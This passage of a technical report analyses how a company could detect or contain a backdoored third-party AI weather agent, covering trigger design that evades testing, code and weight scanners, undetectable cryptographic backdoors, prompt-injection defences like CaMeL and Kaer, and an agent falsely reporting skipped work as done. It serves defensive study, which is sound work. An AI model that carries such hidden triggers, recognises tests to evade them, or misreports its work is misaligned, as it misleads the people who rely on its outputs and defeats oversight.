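Only people who had bet the other way seem to have lost money. No disrupted flights have been reported, but pilots and air traffic controllers use the same station's readings for takeoffs, landings and the choice of runway. Ruben Hallali, who runs the weather company HD Rain, told Insurance Journal that mistakes in the data can be dangerous. His company certifies *parametric insurance*, which pays out when a measurement meets a stated condition, without proof of any loss, so a false reading could trigger a payout there too.

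Hallali noticed the spikes because he was watching the station for his insurance clients. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, noticed them too. They could do so because the readings were public and differed from those at neighbouring stations, and because a rise of 5°C on a cooling evening looks odd. A company that buys forecasts from a private agent has no such outside observers. The attacker could also have made a smaller change. The trader on 15 April needed only a daily maximum other than 18°C, so a reading of 19°C might have been enough and would have attracted much less attention.

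Bets like these give more people a motive to falsify weather data, because anyone can place one, whereas an attacker who grounds a company's flights usually needs a grudge or a competing business. The sums are growing, and in August 2026 *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reported that climate and weather trading at Kalshi, another betting site, was on course for $1.1 billion a year. Kalshi plans to settle some of those bets with data from a single supplier, The Weather Company. Four days after the second spike, Polymarket moved its Paris bets to a station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city.

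## Can vetting find the backdoor before the agent is used?

A company can vet a weather agent by sending it test requests and checking the answers, or by examining its code, training data and model. Sending test requests doesn't require access to the agent's internals, but it can reveal a backdoor only if a request happens to trigger it.

### How many tests it takes

If a share *p* of the possible test requests meets the trigger, the chance that *n* random tests include at least one such request is

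1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a weather agent gives forecasts for every point on a quarter-degree global grid, and its backdoor activates at a single point. The grid has 1,440 × 721 points, or about 1.04 million. A tester who sends 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of hitting the right point, and needs about 3.1 million requests for a 95% chance. At $2 a forecast, 3.1 million requests would cost more than $6 million.

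Testing every point once takes a third as many requests, but that is still far too many for most buyers. A company can reduce the number much further by testing only the places its planner will ask about. If those are 200 airports, it can cover them all with 200 requests, for $400. A backdoor at any other place can't harm the company directly. The table shows how the number of random tests depends on the trigger.

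| Trigger | Requests the tester chooses from | Share that meets the trigger | Random tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grid point | Every point on the globe | 1 in 1,038,240 | 3.1 million |
| One airport | The planner's 200 airports | 1 in 200 | 598 |
| One airport on one date | 200 airports on each of 365 days | 1 in 73,000 | 219,000 |
| One airport for one customer | 200 airports, from a different customer's account | 0 | No number is enough |

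Backdoors triggered by a date are harder to find than the table suggests. A company that runs a model on its own machine can change the date the model receives, but it can't change the clock on a supplier's server. To test every date there, it would have to send requests every day for a year, and it wouldn't trigger the backdoor until the day of the attack.

If a backdoor is triggered only by one customer, tests by anyone else, including a certification body, won't find it. The company has to test from its own account, with the client software and network connection that its planner will use. A model can learn this kind of trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents trained to misbehave when their instructions contain a certain city, such as Reykjavik, or a network address in a certain range. A malicious operator may also recognize a test by its unusual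 requests, such as a new customer asking about 200 airports within a minute, which a planner wouldn't do.

These figures assume the backdoor activates whenever a request meets the trigger. If it activates only half the time, one round of 200 tests has a 50% chance of setting it off, and the company needs five rounds to get above 95%.

Even then, the tester has to recognize the forged forecast among ordinary errors. Suppose 5% of an honest agent's forecasts turn out badly wrong. One round of tests at 200 airports would produce about ten honest errors and one forgery. Running the round on three different days helps, because an honest agent would be badly wrong about a given airport all three times only once in 8,000 cases. But that figure assumes the errors are independent, and a model that misjudges sea fog at an airport today may well do so again tomorrow. If the trigger is a single date,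 the tester can't repeat the test at all.

Small lies are even harder to spot, because one day's weather can't show that a forecast of a 45% chance of rain was false. If the honest figure is 35%, a tester needs about 150 such forecasts for the same airport to get an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that it rains less often than forecast. At one forecast a day, that takes five months.

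### What code scanners catch

An auditor who has the agent's code can search it for the backdoor rule instead of guessing the trigger. Companies and tool directories often leave this search to automatic scanners.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested six scanners in *MalTool*. They used language models to write 1,300 small malicious programs, then hid some of these in 5,727 real tools for AI agents. The programs did 13 kinds of harm, such as leaking data, deleting files and tying up the processor. For comparison, the researchers scanned 1,147 code repositories containing 4,846 unaltered tools. VirusTotal is a general malware service, Bandit and Semgrep search for risky patterns in code, and the other three scanners specialize in agent tools. The ranges in the table cover the kinds of harm and the categories of unaltered tools.

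| Scanner | Altered tools it missed | Ordinary repositories it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 98% to 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 3% to 31% | 51% to 82% |
| Semgrep | 1% to 65% | 8% to 27% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 45% to 82% | 22% to 47% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 10% to 100% | 0% to 2% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 36% to 73% | 26% to 59% |
| All six combined | 1% to 22% | 51% to 82% |

The combined scanner raises an alarm if any of the six scanners does. On average it caught about 92% of the altered tools, but it also flagged about 66% of the ordinary repositories. Two members of the team read 200 of the flagged tools and found nothing explicitly malicious.

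A buyer therefore learns very little when the combined scanner raises an alarm. If one tool in 300 is malicious, roughly the share that ESET found among skills, an alarm raises the probability that a tool is malicious to only about 1 in 214. A clean result is more informative, lowering the probability to about 1 in 1,300, but the scanner would flag most ordinary tools.

These results also provide little evidence about forged data, because none of the 13 kinds of harm was returning a false answer. The closest was inserting false records into an agent's memory or knowledge base, and Cisco's scanner missed every tool that did this. A rule that adds rain to the forecast for one airport only compares a place name and changes a number, without opening a network connection or deleting a file. Legitimate weather programs also do this when they correct for local conditions.

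Hu and colleagues suggest that scanners should compare a tool's description with what its code does. This might expose an unexplained exception for one airport, but someone would still have to judge whether it was a legitimate correction.

The hidden programs in this study also ran every time an agent called the tool, so a tester could expose them by running the tool once in a sealed environment and watching what it did. To expose a backdoor that runs only on a trigger, the tester would again have to supply that trigger. A scanner that reads code can't examine a tool that its operator offers only as a remote service.

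### Screening data and watching the model

An honest operator that trains its own model can screen the training data for poisoned records. Boisvert and colleagues tested this with four guardrail models (language models that flag harmful content). When an attacker supplied poisoned records directly, none of the models caught more than 8% of them. The model that caught the most in the simulated shop also flagged 52% of the clean records, apparently because they contained customers' addresses and card numbers.

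Screening worked better on one set of records, in which a teacher model had followed an instruction planted on a website. These records contained the instruction, and a guardrail called AprielGuard flagged 69% of the poisoned records and none of the clean ones. But it would have missed about 370 of the 1,242 poisoned records, and in an earlier experiment on the same websites, 225 were enough for the backdoor to work. In the shop, the best guardrail caught only 21% of the planted instructions.

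A forged forecast gives a guardrail less evidence of tampering than any of these poisoned records did, because they ended with the agent sending private information to an outside address. An example that pairs a request for one airport with a false rain warning looks like any other rain warning in the data, unless someone checks it against that day's weather.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried a method called Watch the Weights on backdoored models after further training. It calculates how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and finds the main directions of the change. It then measures how strongly each new task activates the model along those directions, and flags tasks outside the range seen on clean examples. The method flagged every task on which the backdoor was active, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless airline tasks and 100% of the harmless web tasks, so it was of little use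 for telling them apart. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the clean examples used to set the normal range, which differed too much from the real tasks. A weather operator might set a better range using years of ordinary requests on file.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models had mixed results as judges of the agents' actions. On the websites, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action without a false alarm. In the customer-service tests, it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless actions. The full GPT-5 caught 29% of the malicious actions on the websites and 23% in customer service. In all of these tests, the malicious action was a call to an outside server, whereas a judge checking a weather agent's answer would have only a plausible forecast to examine.

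### Looking for the trigger inside the model

The largest effort to detect backdoors in finished models is TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the analyst has similar models to compare. *Trigger inversion* runs the model and searches for an input that makes it misbehave. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew.

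Both approaches can mistake a clean model for a backdoored one. Models sometimes learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may flag such a shortcut as a planted trigger. If a weather model overestimates rain at one coastal airport, for example, a detector would have difficulty distinguishing this error from a planted one.

The contests may also have made detection look easier than it is. In a round with language models, the four best detectors perfectly separated clean models from models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Weaker backdoors made much less difference to detection in an earlier round with smaller language models. An unreliable backdoor can still do plenty of harm. If the planner asks for the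 airport's forecast every day, a backdoor that works half the time will falsify about half the forecasts.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model, and they describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. The programme did not cover agents or models with more than seven billion weights.

Microsoft researchers have since had some success finding backdoors in language models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorize the examples used to poison them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate 510 different continuations. A poisoned model often reproduces those examples, including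 the trigger.

The scanner then collects phrases that recur in this text and places each one before a set of ordinary prompts. If a phrase is a real trigger, the model tends to process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the output tends to be less random and very different from what the prompt would otherwise produce. The scanner ranks the phrases by these effects.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and flagged none of 13 clean ones. This is much better than the code scanners did, though with only 13 clean models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner also doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model they tested, a single randomly chosen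 piece of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time on average, although some models responded mainly to particular pieces. Backdoors that respond to inexact triggers might also help a tester who works from outside, if a backdoor meant for one airport also activates for others with similar names.

A backdoored weather model would be hard for this scanner to detect. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, but a forged forecast has to vary with the place and season. The trigger may also be a subject or situation rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the memorization idea on a model whose backdoor responded to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the researchers drew from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text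 would not have activated it. They tested only the sampling step, in a simpler form than Microsoft's, so the full scanner might have done better.

Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are conditions, such as the year being 2028. They assumed that the investigator already knows the payload. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

The recent weight analysis in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks more promising. It found part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors it examined, without running the models or comparing them with known poisoned ones. But both base models were very small by current standards, and an attacker who trained against the method could push the trigger out of first place in its final ranking. The weights of all eight models trained this way still contained evidence of the trigger,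 so a better ranking rule might recover it.

An operator can also watch for a backdoor activating. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model is about to misbehave. In TrojAI's tests, the typical probe separated active backdoors from inactive ones almost perfectly, but the researchers had trained each probe with examples of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites other experiments in which probes worked nearly as well without such examples. Those experiments used models that researchers had built to defect, so it is unclear whether a probe would detect a model that had only learned a false fact about the weather in one place.

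All the methods in this part need the model's weights, so only the publisher of an open-weight model, the website that hosts it and the operator that builds a service on it can use them. The logistics company that buys the forecasts can't, but it can ask the operator to scan its model or admit an outside auditor. This may protect both companies if the operator is honest and the model is poisoned. But a dishonest operator can show the auditor a clean model and run a different one.

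### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

Better scanners may not solve the problem, because some backdoors are as hard to detect as a good cipher is to break. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for certain models in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the program approves it. They call a backdoor *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored program from an honestly trained one.

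Their most general construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the checker overrides the model's normal output. A tester without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, and so of finding even one input that triggers the backdoor. This works for any model and assumes only that *one-way functions* exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. An auditor who reads the model itself may still notice the checker, because this construction doesn't hide it.

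A second construction produces a backdoor that even an auditor with all the weights and training data can't detect. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. Detecting the tampering would require solving a problem about lattices (high-dimensional grids) that cryptographers believe is hard. The proof covers a simple kind of network whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. A variant for another simple network relies on the assumption that a different problem is hard. Neither proof covers the large language models used in today's agents.

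These results show that some remedies are insufficient. The backdoor could still enter through the random numbers even if the company proved mathematically to the bank that it ran the right training program on the right data. The bank could prevent that by supplying the numbers itself or generating them jointly with the company, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this helps only if the company merely provides computing power. A company that also designs the model has many other ways to interfere. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged.

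Outside testing of the weather agent, including the tests of 200 airports, remains useful despite the proofs. The signature trick requires an attacker who can alter the input, but a forecast request comes from the customer. A backdoor that activates on an ordinary request for an ordinary airport therefore has no secret signature to protect it, and a tester who sends the same request will trigger it. An audit of the model is less reliable, because even a perfect search that finds nothing may not prove that the model has no backdoor.

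Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that the most common way of planting a backdoor can't achieve this kind of secrecy. Suppose an attacker teaches a model its trigger only through the labels on poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can then run the same training procedure and get a model that recognizes the trigger about equally well. If the trigger is too complicated to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way.

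Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction became reliable together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the trigger depended on a secret as hard to learn as a cryptographic key.

The argument doesn't refute the 2022 proofs, which concern backdoors planted by other means. Kaneko notes that other researchers have since hidden a key by writing it directly into a model's weights, and that an attacker who can choose the model's function outright can create backdoors that no defence can counter. The defender also needs the weights and many labelled examples of inputs that meet the trigger. A company vetting a new supplier has neither. It would get its first examples from forecasts that had already misled it, so the method is better suited to investigating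 an attack than to preventing one. The argument also excludes systems that consult an outside service, where an attacker could keep the rule out of the model.

### Identity, versions and attestation

Customers can rarely inspect a remote agent, so they may have to rely on other assurances. Most of these are useful, but they don't show that the agent's forecasts are true.

**Registration checks** can establish that a named company controls the agent and its web address. They keep out impostors and make it harder for a banned operator to return under a new name. Kong and colleagues found that not every agent protocol specifies who may register. But even strict checks would admit an operator that uses its real name and turns malicious later, as the developer of postmark-mcp did. They would also admit an honest operator with a poisoned model.

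**Capability benchmarks** measure an agent's average performance. Suppose an honest agent gets 95% of forecasts right. If a backdoor falsifies every forecast for one of 200 airports, the score drops to about 94.5%. A tester who knew the honest score exactly would need about 13,000 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas 200 requests, one per airport, would cover every airport. A benchmark can therefore screen out incompetent suppliers, but a buyer worried about a backdoor should check each airport's results separately. Reputation scores have the same weakness if they average over all of a supplier's past answers.

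**Hashes of descriptions** detect changes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and altering a single character of the file produces a different one. A company can record the hash of an agent card or tool description when it approves a supplier, then refuse to connect if the hash changes. This stops a supplier from quietly adding a hostile instruction to the description. A matching hash doesn't show that the code behind the description is unchanged or that the answers are true. In AIR's experiment, the harmful instructions were on an outside web page, so the hash of the skill's own files would have matched before and after the switch.

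**Pinned versions** go further, because the company keeps running the exact code it reviewed and rejects automatic updates. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version of postmark-mcp would have avoided the malicious one. Pinning doesn't help if the approved version already contains a backdoor set to activate on a later date, and it delays security fixes. It also works only for software that the company runs itself. The operator of a remote weather agent can change the code without changing the version number, and the customer has no way to check.

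**Remote attestation** lets a customer check that an operator is running the software an auditor approved. A chip in the operator's server computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The customer verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. If the hashes match and the chip is sound, the server loaded the approved version.

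Attestation requires the operator to give an auditor its code and model, and to get a new approval for every update. The hash also has to cover everything that affects the answer. If the approved program loads a table of local corrections from a separate database, the operator can add a false correction for one airport without changing the program's hash. The auditor may also fail to find a backdoor in a model it approves, in which case attestation proves only that the customer is getting the approved model, which still contains the backdoor.

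Attestation also does not cover the instruments that supply the readings. On the evening of 15 April 2026, an attested agent connected to the sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport would have reported 21.9°C with a valid attestation.

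## Can the receiving system catch or contain a false report?

A company that cannot rule out a backdoor in a third-party weather agent can still compare the agent's reports with those from other sources. It can also limit what its planning agent may do based on a single report, which reduces the damage if a false forecast goes undetected.

### Outvoting a false report

Suppose a planner asks three suppliers how hard it will rain at an airport and receives 2, 3 and 40 millimetres an hour. The mean is 15, which is far from all three reports. The median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, is 3. If the highest report were 400, the mean would rise to 135, but the median would still be 3.

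If a planner has 2*f* + 1 reports and at most *f* of them are false, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest reports. If the median were higher than every honest report, then the median and the *f* reports ranked above it would all be false. That would make *f* + 1 false reports, which is more than the *f* allowed. The same argument shows that the median can't be lower than every honest report.

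| Honest reports (mm an hour) | False reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| 38, 40 | 0 | 26 | 38 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 40, 40 | 17.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 40, 40 | 27.3 | 40 |

The median also works against a supplier that hides a storm, as the second row shows. It fails in the last row because most of the reports are false. With two suppliers, a planner can tell that they disagree but not which one is wrong. Three suppliers are enough to outvote one false report, and five are enough to outvote two. At $2 a forecast, five reports cost $10, which is trivial compared with a $60,000 cancellation.

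However, a median within the honest range can still lead to the wrong decision, because honest forecasts differ. Suppose the planner cancels a flight when the risk of a storm exceeds 20%, and two honest suppliers report 15% and 30%. A third supplier can get the flight cancelled by reporting 35%, or get it to depart by reporting 5%. The median still limits the harm if the true risk lies between the two honest reports. Using the earlier costs of $60,000 for a cancellation and $300,000 for a storm that hits the flight, the expected cost of the wrong decision is then at most $30,000, compared with $180,000 for hiding an 80% risk from a planner with a single supplier.

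Honest suppliers may also disagree about timing. Suppose all three forecast one hour of heavy rain, at 40 millimetres, but one expects it at 9 o'clock, another at 10 and another at 11. If the planner takes the median for each hour, it gets zero all morning, although every supplier forecast a storm. It should instead take each supplier's highest hourly figure for the morning and then the median of those, which is 40.

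### Several suppliers with one source

The median protects a planner only if its suppliers don't fail together. Suppose each of three suppliers gives a false forecast for the airport on 1% of days, independently of the others. At least two are then wrong on about 0.03% of days, or once in nine years. But if two buy their readings from the same company, and that company's data is false on 1% of days, the median is false on about 1% of days. The planner is no safer than with one supplier, and it may be more confident because two forecasts agree.

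Suppliers that use separate data can still fail together. Two honest operators might build their agents on the same poisoned open-weight model, so that the backdoor activates in both when a request names a certain airport. One attacker might also run several agents under different names. A company should therefore count suppliers that could fail together as a single supplier when it calculates how many false reports it can outvote.

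The receiving system can ask suppliers which data and models they use, though some will treat this as a trade secret. It can also check how often their past errors coincide. If two suppliers are each badly wrong on 5% of days and their errors are independent, they will both be badly wrong on the same day about once a year. If that happens ten times a year, they may well share a source, although some kinds of weather are hard for every forecaster. Forecasts that match to the last decimal place are stronger evidence of a shared source. But if two suppliers share a backdoor that has not yet activated, the receiving system can't detect it from their past errors.

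A different kind of measurement is often a better check than another forecast. The airport's rain gauge or a radar image could contradict a forged report of heavy rain, just as readings from neighbouring stations exposed the temperature spikes in Paris. Gauges and radar show only the current weather, so they help only in the last hours before departure.

### A lone warning may be right

A planner that uses the median of its suppliers' rainfall reports ignores an outlying report of 40 millimetres, but the supplier that sent it may have a newer radar image than the others.

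Suppose storms hit the airport on 2% of days. Each of the three suppliers forecasts 60% of the real storms and raises a false alarm on 3% of calm days, and their errors are independent. If exactly one supplier warns of a storm, the chance that the storm is real is about 6.5%, more than three times the usual risk. If a backdoor also makes one supplier forge a warning on one calm day in 200, that chance falls only to 6.2%.

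A 6.5% risk is too low to justify cancelling the flight but high enough to justify checking further. If the flight leaves as planned, the company's expected loss is $19,500. If a check could reliably show whether the storm is real, the company would cancel only for a real storm, and its expected loss would fall to $3,900. The check is therefore worth up to $15,600, far more than the price of a radar image or a phone call to the airport.

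When suppliers disagree, the planner should look for further evidence from a source that none of them uses, and pause if it can't find any in time. Ordinary software should trigger this check, because comparing three numbers doesn't require a language model, and prompts that told agents to verify suspicious data had only a modest effect.

### Checking the reasoning behind an answer

A planner might also decide between conflicting answers by examining the reasoning behind them. Fan and Li (2025) tested this in *PeerGuard* with pairs of agents that answered multiple-choice questions. Each agent wrote out its reasoning, and the other checked whether the reasoning supported the answer. The backdoor was a hidden instruction to choose option C whenever the question contained a certain nonsense word.

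Without the defence, the backdoored agents gave the wrong answer to more than 90% of the questions that contained the trigger. Some of these errors were easy to spot once the agents showed their reasoning. One agent explained that gravity keeps the planets in orbit, then chose C, "electrical". The defence caught between 77% and 97% of the triggered answers and raised false alarms on fewer than 9% of ordinary ones. It worked about as well when both agents had the backdoor, because a backdoored agent could still notice when its partner's reasoning didn't match its answer.

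These tests used GPT-4o and Llama 3, both now old, and a crude backdoor that changed the answer but left the reasoning intact. A weather agent might return a number without any reasoning, and the A2A protocol doesn't let the planner see the agent's internal reasoning. The planner could ask for an explanation, but it would come from the same supplier. If a coded rule altered the radar readings before the agent saw them, the agent could reason correctly and still produce a false forecast.

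It would be more useful to ask the supplier for the readings themselves than for an account of its thinking, because the planner could compare the readings with public data from the same stations.

### Why defences against prompt injection let false numbers through

The strong defences that developers have built against prompt injection mostly don't stop false data. One example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025.

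CaMeL divides an agent's work between two language models. One receives the user's request but no outside data, and writes the plan as a short program. The other reads the outside data and extracts values from it, but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from. It can enforce policies, such as a ban on emailing private data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

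Suppose the program fetches a forecast and cancels the flight if the forecast exceeds 20 millimetres an hour. If the forecast contained a hidden command to email the customer list, the command would have no effect, because the planning model never reads the forecast and the program has no step that sends email. But a false forecast of 40 millimetres an hour would make the interpreter cancel the flight, as the program requires.

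CaMeL's designers showed that even when the models are separated, an attacker may still be able to manipulate the data that a correctly chosen tool receives, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on their system. They therefore added the records of origin and the policies. However, a false forecast from an approved weather supplier has the origin that a policy would expect.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of CaMeL's designers, states more explicitly that fixing the plan in advance does not prevent attacks through the data. It uses the term *branch steering* for attacks in which false data sends a program down a harmful path that the plan already contains, as the false 40 does in the flight example.

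Foerster and colleagues studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. They considered two cross-checks, comparing the screenshot with the web page's underlying code and asking a second vision model, and devised attacks on both. In one attack, an attacker puts a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, so the notice appears on the screen and in the code. The comparison fails because the screenshot and the code both come from the same web page.

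A filter that accepts only structured fields can also miss false reports. If it requires a number between 0 and 200, it blocks hidden commands and values outside that range, but it accepts a false value of 40.

Test results for these defences can therefore give a false impression of safety. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in teams of agents. Injected instructions succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. The remaining successes occurred when one agent copied outside text into its instructions to another. When agents were then made to send each other instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded. But every attack in the test was an injected instruction, so the result doesn't show how the system would handle a false number.

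They also observed a failure closer to the weather example. When some agents couldn't find data for the equipment or dates requested, they returned data for something similar. The requesting agent had already settled on its plan and could carry on without noticing. A planner might use a forecast for the wrong airport in the same way. A few lines of code could prevent that by comparing the airport and date in the reply with those in the request, but this check wouldn't catch a false number for the right airport.

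CaMeL's records of origin could still help if, for example, an operator wrote a policy that permits a cancellation only when forecasts from two suppliers support it. But the forecast determines whether the program cancels the flight, and it doesn't appear in the cancel command. The command contains only the flight number, which came from the company itself, so a policy that examines only the command's contents would find no outside data. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite other researchers who found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss similar dependencies.

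Attackers can also disguise outside content as information that an agent trusts, such as a sender's name. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this against agents with recent defences. Disguised data succeeded up to 50.0% of the time, compared with at most 0.7% for injected instructions. The paper assumed that the tools were honest, but a dishonest weather supplier wouldn't need a disguise, because the planner already trusts its forecasts.

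### Checking authority and revising the plan

Other defences examine what one agent passes to another. Liu and colleagues built a guard for the agent teams in *Agent-Canary-Mas* and tested it on 195 pairs of finance tasks with one model. The guard checks whether a participant is who it claims to be, whether it is authorized to provide what it sends, and whether a message belongs to the current task. If the evidence is unclear, a language model reviews the case. The guard can allow a message, reject it, restrict its use or request new evidence.

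The guard reduced the local success rate from 86.1% to 53.8% on average, and the consequence rate from 65.5% to 31.2%. Because the consequence rate counts only attacks that succeeded locally, multiplying the two averages gives a rough estimate of the share of attacks that changed the outcome, which fell from 56% to 17%. But the guard also reduced the share of pairs in which both versions of a task finished, from about 99.8% to 95.1%. This share was lowest, at 76.7%, when agents on the BCS protocol misstated their abilities.

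The table gives the results for content-authority attacks, the kind closest to a forged forecast.

| Protocol | Local success, without and with the guard | Consequence rate, without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 96.3%, 33.0% | 86.7%, 16.7% |
| ANP | 100%, 92.9% | 13.3%, 0% |
| BCS | 73.3%, 69.3% | 66.7%, 40.0% |

The design provides only 15 task pairs for each row, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

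The guard doesn't check whether content is true, so a forged forecast from an authorized weather agent would probably pass. But it can let an agent use a message as data without letting the message authorize an action. This may be why 92.9% of the attacks over ANP got their content to the next agent but none changed the outcome. A logistics company could similarly let a single forecast inform a plan but not cancel a flight by itself.

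*Kaer* protects a different step, in which a planner revises its plan because an agent has failed. A malicious agent could use its failure report to tell the planner what to do next. In *Kaer*, the agent instead has to choose a reason from a fixed list, such as a missing file or refused access, and the planner never reads its report. The planner can make only seven kinds of change, such as adding a step or giving the job to another agent. Ordinary software then checks the new plan against the operator's policies.

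With GPT-5.6 Sol, *Kaer* blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 69.8% for an earlier defence, ControlValve, and 35.0% for a system with no defence. When all the agents were honest, it completed 64.3% of the tasks, compared with 54.3% for ControlValve and 91.4% for the undefended system. Many of the tasks it failed required details that the fixed list of reasons could not convey, such as the location of a missing file.

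*Kaer* keeps a malicious agent from steering the new plan, but it doesn't check whether an agent's output is correct. In one attack, an agent skipped its work and reported the work as done. This attack succeeded in 34% of trials against *Kaer* but never against the undefended system, whose coordinator reads every reply. If a weather agent returned a false forecast and reported success, that would not trigger a revision of the plan in *Kaer*.

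The researchers later added a language model that checks whether each output does what the instructions asked. The check raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% on two GPT-5.6 models against an agent that always reported success. But these attacks used injected instructions or skipped work. A false figure of 40 millimetres is a complete answer to a request for tomorrow's rainfall, so the check would probably accept the figure unless it could also see another supplier's forecast.

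*Kaer* could be more useful once something else has raised a doubt. An agent can report that a value contradicts evidence it has verified, or that a result lacks the required confirmation. The suggested repairs include obtaining the value again and adding a verification step, so the planner could request another forecast without reading any explanation from the suspect supplier.

### Limits on what the planner can do

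If a false forecast passes every check, the harm depends on what the planner can do without permission. Tallam and Miller (2025) propose sorting actions by risk in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. An agent could read data freely, but would need quick confirmation for some changes within the user's own systems and strong approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. A planner might then request forecasts freely but need approval to cancel a flight. It should also need strong approval to let a flight depart, since that is irreversible too.

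A company can also divide a drastic action into smaller steps. Suppose the planner can hold a flight for two hours at a cost of $4,000, after which radar shows reliably whether the storm is real. Cancelling at once costs $60,000. Holding first costs $4,000, plus another $60,000 if the storm is real, so it is cheaper on average if more than one warning in 15 is false.

Waiting can also make the precaution more expensive. If cancelling after the hold costs $80,000 because the passengers are already at the airport, holding first is cheaper only if more than 30% of warnings are false. Some warnings leave no time to wait, such as a flash-flood warning for a road that trucks are already using.

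A hold does not protect against a hidden storm, because no warning arrives to prompt it. To guard against one, the planner would have to get a fresh forecast from a second supplier before every departure. At 50 flights a day and $2 a forecast, this would cost $36,500 a year, far less than the $180,000 expected loss from sending one flight into an 80% risk.

Spending caps limit the damage one false report can do. If a forged storm report leads the planner to cancel ten flights, at an expected loss of $45,000 each, the company loses $450,000. If the planner can cancel only two flights without permission, the loss is $90,000. But if the report is true and the risk of a storm is 80%, letting the other eight flights leave because the planner has reached its cap adds an expected $1.44 million in costs. When the planner reaches its cap, the system should therefore hold the remaining flights until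 a person decides what to do.

A spending cap doesn't protect against a report that hides a storm, because letting a flight depart doesn't count as spending. An attacker can also stay under a daily cap by causing small losses on many days. A separate monthly limit on spending that depends on any one supplier would make this harder.

Human approval helps only if the person sees evidence that the planner didn't have or didn't use. In the attacks by Choi and colleagues, coding agents asked the user before running a harmful command, but justified the command with the forged information, so the user was likely to agree. A dispatcher who reads only the planner's summary of a forged forecast is likely to agree too. The approval request should show each supplier's original report and its time, and any recent observations.

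Too many requests also make approval less effective. Tallam and Miller warn that people who see constant security prompts start approving them without reading. If a planner makes 200 decisions a day and each takes two minutes to review, a dispatcher would spend almost seven hours on them. Reviewing only the ten with the largest possible losses would take 20 minutes. The company should rank decisions by possible loss, because ranking them by planned spending would never send a departure to the dispatcher.

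Approval can also arrive too late. If a flight leaves in 20 minutes and the dispatcher needs 30, the outcome depends on what the planner does without an answer. A safe default for an aircraft at the gate is to stay there. An aircraft already in the air can't simply wait, so the company might load extra fuel before takeoff so that it can divert. For a truck carrying urgent medicine, a long delay could be more dangerous than a wet road. The operator has to choose in advance a default for each kind of action, by comparing the worst result of waiting with the worst result of going ahead.

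If the default is to hold flights whenever suppliers disagree, a backdoored supplier can delay a flight by contradicting the others. This default is usually still worthwhile, since a hold costs $4,000 and flying when a storm is certain costs $240,000 more than cancelling. Forcing one hold every day would cost the company $1.46 million a year, but a supplier that disagreed with all the others every day would soon lose its contract.

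## Can a false report be traced and its source held responsible?

A company that finds out it cancelled a flight over a false storm report can't undo the cancellation. To try to stop the next forgery and recover some of its money, it has to prove who sent the report.

### What a signature proves

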